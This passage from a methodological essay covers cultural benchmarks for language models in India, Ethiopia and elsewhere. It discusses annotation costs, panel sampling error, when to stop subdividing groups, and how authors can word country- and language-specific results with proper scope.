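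Involving a community does not guarantee a representative panel. All 15 writers in the pilot were aged 19 to 36 and regularly used chatbots, and only one had no education beyond high school. The examples they received also influenced their questions. After seeing one about snakebites, several wrote about rat bites. Their questions tended to be less urgent than those people bring to a health service, so Hamna and colleagues suggest adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums.

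### What did it cost?

OpenAI does not state what IndQA cost, but the pilot's pay rates allow a rough estimate for community work. Workers earned 10 rupees for writing a question and 20 for evaluating a response, so the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. Rating three models' answers to each question once and comparing each pair of answers once would cost another 97,200 rupees, or about $1,100.

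Bhat and colleagues later expanded the project to 23,785 questions in 11 languages, an average of 540 per language in each of four fields (health, law, education and finance). They also collected about 150,000 human judgments. At the pilot's rates, writing the questions would have cost about $2,700 and judging about $34,000. Adding one more language would cost roughly $3,300 for writing and judging.

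These estimates leave out most of the staff. Each language needed a coordinator to train and advise the writers, and language experts to check the questions. The 14 civil-society organisations received no payment, though Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them in future. In the pilot, such organisations could spare a few hour-long sessions but did not have time to write questions and answers or rate many responses.

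Costs would also be higher where no network of workers exists yet. Karya's *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* states that Karya completed a large multilingual evaluation for Microsoft Research within three weeks. The earlier *PARIKSHA* project had gathered 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages. A team that first had to find speakers of a small language could not work that fast.

Developers can reuse a question set, but each new model's answers have to be judged. *UPDESH* (2025), a project to create training data for Indian languages, used the pilot's method to collect 4,399 questions. It then made 91,982 comparisons between models, about 21 per question.

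Automatic judges would be cheaper, but they may replace coverage error with a different error. In the pilot, two judge models' ratings correlated only weakly with human ratings, at about 0.13. In the larger study, four judge models together ranked GPT-5 first, while people who rated its answers one at a time ranked it last. People who compared pairs of answers ranked it second, so human rankings also depended on the task. Hamna and colleagues suggest using judge models for a first ranking and people for the most important decisions. A judge's agreement with humans would need to be checked in each new language.

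Wider coverage can also reveal differences that matter when choosing a model. Human ratings of the best and worst models, on a scale from 1 to 3, differed by 0.17 points in Kannada but 0.73 in Assamese. A developer choosing a model for Assamese speakers could learn little from a test in Kannada or from a national average.

### Objections to ever finer groups

Any group can be divided again. India has 36 states and union territories. Splitting each by town and countryside, four religious groups and three income levels produces 864 groups, and five annotators for each would mean recruiting 4,320 people. These groups would still leave out caste, age and dialect. Some would have almost no members, and many people would not fit neatly into any of them.

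Dividing a benchmark into finer groups also requires more questions in total. If a model's accuracy is around 80%, detecting a ten-point difference between two groups takes at least 120 independent questions in each, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 490. If builders divide a fixed budget among more groups, each group will eventually have too few questions to distinguish real differences from noise.

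Small samples can also create stereotypes. Suppose half the people in a region bring clothes to a naming ceremony and half bring money. In a random panel of five, the chance that at least four give the same answer is 37.5%. A four-of-five rule, as in INDICA, would therefore often record one of the two practices as the region's custom. With 20 people and the same 80% threshold, the chance falls to about 1%. Recording how many people gave each answer also helps.

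Community representatives can oversimplify too. In a workshop for the larger Indian study, a representative from Nagaland, a small state in the north-east, objected to models recommending digital and AI courses as a path to a stable career. The representative said young people there generally hope to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. The criticism was useful because the models' advice had ignored local conditions. But if a developer made beauty and spa work the gold answer for Nagaland, a student there who wanted to become an engineer might get worse advice than before.

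Some communities may not want outsiders to collect their knowledge. A ceremony may be private or sacred, or people may object to a company using their customs to improve a product while giving them nothing in return. A minority that fears persecution may not want software that can recognise its members by their speech or habits.

In the pilot, writers could skip topics, the team removed personal information, and the organisations that shared real questions from their chatbots had the users' informed consent. These measures protect individuals but do not settle whether one willing person should be allowed to disclose a ritual that others in the community want to keep private. Settling that requires asking the community's own institutions, which may disagree with each other, and giving them some control over how others use the data. The Collective Intelligence Project wants civil-society groups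 to have evaluation methods that they can "own, adapt, and use together", and reports interest from Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka.

If a community refuses to take part, benchmark builders should leave it untested and account for the missing share in the range they give for the national score. Using outsiders' answers instead would override the refusal and probably produce worse data.

### When to stop

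These objections are good reasons to stop dividing at some point, but not to stop at the country. The right point depends on what the score is for. Builders can stop adding groups when the largest plausible coverage error is too small to change the decision that the score will inform:

u × d < t

In this rule, u is the share of people left out, d is the largest plausible gap between their score and that of the groups tested, and t is the smallest error that would change the decision. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a model reaches 75% for the country as a whole. The groups tested so far average 78%, so an error of three points would change the conclusion. If the gap could be as large as 30 points, the ministry can leave out no more than 10% of the population. If evidence from similar groups suggests that the gap is at most five points, the ministry can leave out up to 60%.

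The rule for an average is not enough for a service that promises to help everyone, because a very poor result for a small group barely changes the national score. Builders of such a service should leave out u and compare d with t separately for each group the service will reach. They should also set a lower t where mistakes do more harm. A chatbot that suggests wedding gifts may need tests in only a few broad regions. One that advises pregnant women in Nagaland needs to be tested with women there, in the languages they use, even if India's national score is excellent.

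## How should authors word a result for one country or language?

A paper could report a score of 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic as a fact about one set of answers, about Amharic speakers, about Ethiopians or about "Ethiopian culture". The broader claims need evidence beyond the score itself.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what researchers want to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. For example, they consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for that subject, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure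 of logical reasoning. People can make a similar mistake with cultural benchmarks by treating a score on questions about food and holidays as evidence about a whole culture.

### From a set of answers to "the culture"

The Ethiopian result could support any of five claims, depending on what other evidence the authors have:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The models gave an accepted answer to 12% of these questions in Amharic. | The questions, prompts, model versions and scoring rule |
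| The models rarely know what these five annotators consider normal. | A check of the scoring by Amharic readers, and the same questions in a language the models handle well |
| The models rarely know what Amharic speakers in Ethiopia consider normal. | A larger panel that varies in age, sex, education and home region |
| The models rarely know what people in Ethiopia consider normal. | Panels from the other language groups, or a range that allows for their absence |
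| The models know little about Ethiopian culture. | A definition of culture, and tests of everything the definition includes |

A wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the knowledge. Models did much better on BLEnD's Ethiopian questions in English than in Amharic, so weak Amharic accounts for many of the failures. Authors without such a comparison should write that a model "answered" 12% of the questions correctly, and avoid saying what it "knows".

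Generalising from five annotators to all speakers is a problem of sample size as well as selection. Suppose a share p of Amharic speakers would give a particular answer. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen speakers give it is

5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>5</sup>

If 34% of speakers would give an answer, the chance that at least four of five annotators give it is only 5%. After a four-to-one vote, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that at least 34% of speakers would give the answer, but not that most would. Five votes out of five raise this lower limit to 55%, and 16 out of 20 raise it to 60%. Writing "four of five annotators named kimchi" is safer than writing "South Koreans name kimchi".

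These limits apply to a single question. Over hundreds of questions, some of the chance errors cancel out, but errors from a one-sided panel remain. For example, five young men may misjudge what older women do in much the same way on every question about weddings.

The speakers of a language and the people of a country overlap, but neither group contains the other. Many Ethiopians speak Amharic as a second language and follow other customs at home, while some native speakers live abroad. In XL-SafetyBench, all the Arabic scenarios concern the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals. A result from these scenarios is therefore a poor guide to Arabic speakers in general and to residents of the Emirates as a whole. Authors can avoid generalizing to either group by naming both the language and the country, as in "Arabic speakers in the United Arab Emirates".

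However large the sample, a claim about "the culture" isn't justified unless the authors say what they mean by it. Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately and, for contested terms, suggest also stating what the term excludes. A cultural benchmark could state that it covers knowledge of food, sport, family, education, work and holidays, but not values or the ability to notice a taboo unprompted. Often it is simplest to leave out the word "culture" and name the topics.

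### Ethiopia in the *International AI Safety Report*

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises research for policymakers. It reports that models in one study were right 79% of the time on everyday US culture and 12% of the time on Ethiopian culture. These figures match BLEnD's averages for the United States in English and Ethiopia in Amharic.

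"In one study" usefully limits the claim, but the sentence names neither language. This omission is worse because the authors have just described lower performance in some languages, and they write that the disparity "extends to cultural knowledge". Readers will probably take the 67-point gap as a lack of knowledge on top of the language problem, although a large part of it appears only when the Ethiopian questions are in Amharic. The passage is also in a section on current capabilities, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

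Bengio and colleagues warn soon afterwards that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt. Readers cannot tell from such a general warning which of the many figures are affected, or by how much.

A paper about the same result could use this title:

> Language Models Answer Far Fewer Questions About Ethiopia in Amharic Than About the United States in English

The title has no room for numbers or methods, but it names both languages and makes no claim about why the scores differ. An abstract can add the date, the format and the most informative comparison:

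> Language models tested in 2024 averaged 79% on short-answer questions about daily life in the United States, asked in English, and 12% on those about Ethiopia, asked in Amharic. When 15 of the models answered the Ethiopian questions in English, they averaged 41%, so the gap reflects language skill as well as knowledge. The accepted answers for Ethiopia came from five men under 40.

A table caption should let someone understand the numbers without the rest of the paper:

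> Scores are the average accuracy of 15 language models, tested in 2024, on up to 500 short-answer questions about daily life. Row labels give the country and the language of the questions: United States (English), Ethiopia (English) and Ethiopia (Amharic). A response counts as correct if it contains any annotator's answer. The matching software rejected some valid answers, and human review suggests that GPT-4's Amharic score should be about 21 points higher. The benchmark has no questions in Oromo, Tigrinya or Somali.

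### India and Türkiye in XL-SafetyBench

Choi and colleagues word their results more carefully than many authors. Their abstract refers to "country-language pairs", and when they report that cultural awareness falls below 40% for India and Türkiye, they add in the same sentence that their design cannot separate the effects of language and country. But the columns of their results table have only country codes, such as "IN" and "TR", so anyone who copies the table will copy an average of 37.7% for India with no sign that the scenarios were in Hindi. They state in the limitations section that the benchmark does not systematically cover regional dialects.

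A title for the result on India could be:

> Language Models Miss More Norm Violations in Hindi Scenarios About India Than in English Scenarios About the United States

For an abstract:

> Ten leading models recognised an average of 38% of the norm violations in Hindi scenarios about India and 70% in English scenarios about the United States. The two sets of scenarios use different languages and each tests its own 20 norms, so the gap could come from the language, the choice of norms or the models' knowledge of the country.

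And for the table:

> Cultural Sensitivity Rate is the percentage of relevant responses that recognise a norm violation. Column labels give the country and language, such as India (Hindi) and Türkiye (Turkish). Each column has 100 scenarios about 20 norms, which two university-educated native speakers helped to select. The scenarios do not systematically cover dialects. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and people checked its judgments for all ten countries except France, Indonesia and Türkiye.

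A caveat can also be too cautious. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues put the Indian scenarios into English, which raised scores by no more than 4.2 points. If that is typical of all ten models, about 28 of the 32 points between India and the United States would remain with both countries tested in English. The authors could therefore say that the prompt's language explains little of this gap, which is more informative than saying they cannot separate the two effects.

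The choice of norms is a more serious problem for this comparison, and the paper's limitations section does not mention it. The 20 Indian norms may be harder to spot than the 20 American ones, and testing in English would not remove that difference.

### When critics overclaim

Critics of country-level benchmarks can make the same kind of mistake. *Common to Whom?* concludes that cultural commonsense is regional, not national, based on evidence from 25 people in India. In the ethics section, the researchers write that the answers reflect what people in their sample share and are not authoritative claims about whole populations. The conclusion omits this limit and does not restrict the claim to India.

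The study does give good evidence against treating India as uniform, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that it isn't. When asked about games at harvest festivals, the southern panel named *jallikattu*, a sport in which people try to hold on to a bull, and the central panel named kite flying. A benchmark with one gold answer for the whole country would mark one of these answers wrong.

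Showing that customs are mainly regional is harder, because it requires comparing region with other divisions, such as religion, caste, and city or countryside, which the study did not do. In nearly half of all cases, people within a region also disagreed too much to produce a gold answer. Claiming that cultural commonsense is regional everywhere would require similar studies in many countries.

The abstract also leaves out a denominator. It reports that all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of questions, which is 52 of the 132 questions on which every region had a gold answer. Those 52 are 10% of all 515 questions in the benchmark. The paper uses the larger denominator for its results by topic, so agreement is 39.4% overall but below 23% for every topic. Readers who see both sets of figures could easily think one is a mistake.

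A version that stays closer to the evidence would be:

> In 2025, we asked five people from each of five Indian regions about everyday customs. There was a consensus within every region on 132 of 611 questions, and it was the same in all five on 52 of them. We did not test whether religion, caste or urban residence divides people more than region does.

This is less striking than the original conclusion, but it is still a strong argument against relying on one national answer.

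### A template for scope statements

Several documentation proposals already cover much of what authors need to report. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset have a data statement describing why its creators chose the texts, which language variety the texts use, who the speakers and annotators are, and when and where people produced the material. The full statement would accompany the dataset, and papers that use the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

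Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, makes a more specific proposal for cultural benchmarks. Every benchmark would come with a "representation audit", which reports

- whether native speakers wrote the questions or the team translated them
- which language varieties the questions include
- whether the prompts concern dominant or minority groups
- how local people checked the material

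Under the proposal, authors would analyse missing groups in the main evaluation, not in an appendix. Authors who claim that their results generalise broadly would also state whether they tested standard or non-standard varieties. The proposal draws on more than 50 earlier papers but includes no experiment, so it does not show whether such analyses change how people use the scores.

A data statement or an audit describes a dataset. A scope statement is shorter and accompanies a particular result, saying which people, places, languages and tasks the result applies to. Authors could adapt this template:

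> [Model and test date] scored [result, with uncertainty] on [number and format of questions] about [topics] in [place], written in [language variety and script]. In [year], [number] people per question, from [places and social groups], gave the accepted answers. The panel did not include [main groups left out], who make up about [share] of the population.

For GPT-5.4's result on India in XL-SafetyBench, a scope statement might read:

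> GPT-5.4 recognised 63% (±9 to ±21 points) of the norm violations in 100 scenarios about India, written in Hindi in the Devanagari script. Two university-educated native speakers, each with at least 15 years' residence in India, helped select the 20 underlying norms. The test did not include India's other languages or systematically cover dialects of Hindi.

The range for the margin of error is wide because it is unclear how far the five scenarios for each norm count as separate tests. A fuller version would add the date of the test and the annotators' home regions.

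In the template, "Mongolian" is not specific enough for the language variety, because people in China and Mongolia mostly use different scripts. Standard language tags can distinguish Mongolian in the traditional script in China (mn-Mong-CN) from Mongolian in Cyrillic in Mongolia (mn-Cyrl-MN). Many dialects have no tag of their own, so authors should also describe the variety in words.

Authors should report the number of annotators per question. BLEnD recruited 119 people for the United Kingdom, but only five answered each question. Readers who saw only the total could greatly overestimate how many people each gold answer is based on.

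The year annotators answered matters as well as the date of the model, because customs change. Bagheri Nezhad recommends giving cultural datasets version numbers and asking communities to recheck them periodically. Otherwise, a model that correctly describes a new custom could lose points because the gold answer is outdated.

Authors sometimes cannot say which groups are missing because they did not collect the relevant information. Choi and colleagues, for example, report their annotators' sex and education but not their socioeconomic status, which they did not record. In such cases, authors should state that the panel's class background is unknown, because leaving this out could suggest that the panel was representative.

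Authors omit uncertainty more often than any other part of a scope statement. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When authors do give a margin of error, it usually covers only the error that is easiest to calculate. For BLEnD's Ethiopian average in Amharic, the choice of about 500 questions contributes an error of roughly three points, while automatic scoring may have lowered GPT-4's result by 21 points. If there is room to report only one source of error, authors should report the largest.

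### Four common claims

The table below gives example wording for a high score, a low score, a ranking and a claim that a model is ready for use. The first three use results from XL-SafetyBench, and the last is hypothetical.

| Claim | Too broad | Better |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Gemini 3.1 Pro understands Korean culture. | Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 89% of the norm violations in 100 Korean scenarios about South Korea. |
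| Low score | Mistral Large 3 knows almost nothing about Turkish customs. | Mistral Large 3 recognised only 3% of the norm violations in Turkish scenarios that did not ask about them. |
| Ranking | Models know Indonesia better than Germany or Japan. | Average scores for Indonesia, Germany and Japan were within 1.4 points of each other, too close to rank. |
| Readiness | Our chatbot is ready for Indonesia. | Our chatbot met our target for questions about wedding etiquette in Indonesian. We have not tested it in Javanese or Sundanese. |

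A low score is usually harder to interpret than a high one. To flag a Korean taboo inside a longer request, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to interpret the Korean correctly, recall the norm and mention it. Failure at any one step is enough to produce a low score. Authors should therefore examine a sample of the wrong answers, as Bean and colleagues recommend, before they explain a low score.

A high score can overstate what a model knows, because the model may have seen the questions during training or the multiple-choice format may give away the answers. Even if neither happened, a score of 89% covers only 20 norms, and the selection favoured norms that people observe nationwide.

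Rankings of countries need the most caution, because they combine the errors in two or more scores. At a minimum, authors should have comparable questions and a margin of error for each difference. If each country has its own language, authors are ranking country-language pairs. Rankings of models on one country are safer, but a model that leads in Hindi may not lead in Tamil.

A benchmark score alone cannot support a claim that a product is ready for its users. XL-SafetyBench tests single replies in text, so it does not show how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, or what an AI agent does when it books a venue or orders gifts for someone. Developers should name the task and the intended users, state the target they set before testing, and report the result for the group that the product served worst. Bagheri Nezhad similarly argues that claims about cultural competence should be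 limited to the settings that researchers have tested.

### What if readers ignore the caveats?

Some authors may object that careful wording is pointless because people remember the number and forget the caveat. The sentence about Ethiopia supports part of this objection, because BLEnD's results specify the language of the questions, but a team of experts left it out when they summarised the results for policymakers.

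Authors have good reason to state the scope in the claim itself, because people who cite a result tend to copy from the title, the abstract or a table and rarely carry over the limitations section. Adding "in English" and "in Amharic" to the sentence in the *International AI Safety Report* would take four words. Bean and colleagues suggest that authors publish a completed validity checklist as an appendix. That would help reviewers and other benchmark builders but do little for someone who reads only the headline figure.

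Authors can start with the conditions that change the result most, because a title cannot hold every condition and a long list would make the important ones hard to find. For Ethiopia, the language and the question format each change GPT-4's result by at least 20 points, so both belong in the abstract, and the language also belongs in the title. Prompt wording can stay in the methods section unless tests show that it also has a large effect.

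Row labels are especially useful because they stay with the numbers when someone copies a table. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) use labels such as "Finland+Finnish" and "Finland+Swedish" in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, a study of how commercial image generators rewrite a user's request before drawing a picture. The study covers 31 combinations of language and place, which the researchers call "contexts" rather than countries, partly because they include Palestine and Taiwan, whose political status is contested.

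The labels show a difference that a single row for Finland would have hidden. For requests in Finnish, the rewritten versions differed most from what the systems produced when the request named no place. For requests in Swedish, one system showed the strongest tendency to add the same few distinctive words, such as "snow", whatever the topic.

The researchers often write just "Switzerland" when they discuss this narrowing of vocabulary. The shorter name is reasonable there because all three Swiss language versions scored high on every system. Authors can drop the language from a claim once they have tested several of a country's languages and found similar results.

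The same study has good row labels, but its abstract describes the rewriting step as a cause of stereotyped images without saying where the researchers tested this. Urman and colleagues say in their limitations section that the main causal evidence covers only requests in English about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with a smaller case study of Switzerland. They also warn against applying their rankings to places they did not test. Naming the five countries in the abstract would have added about a dozen words.
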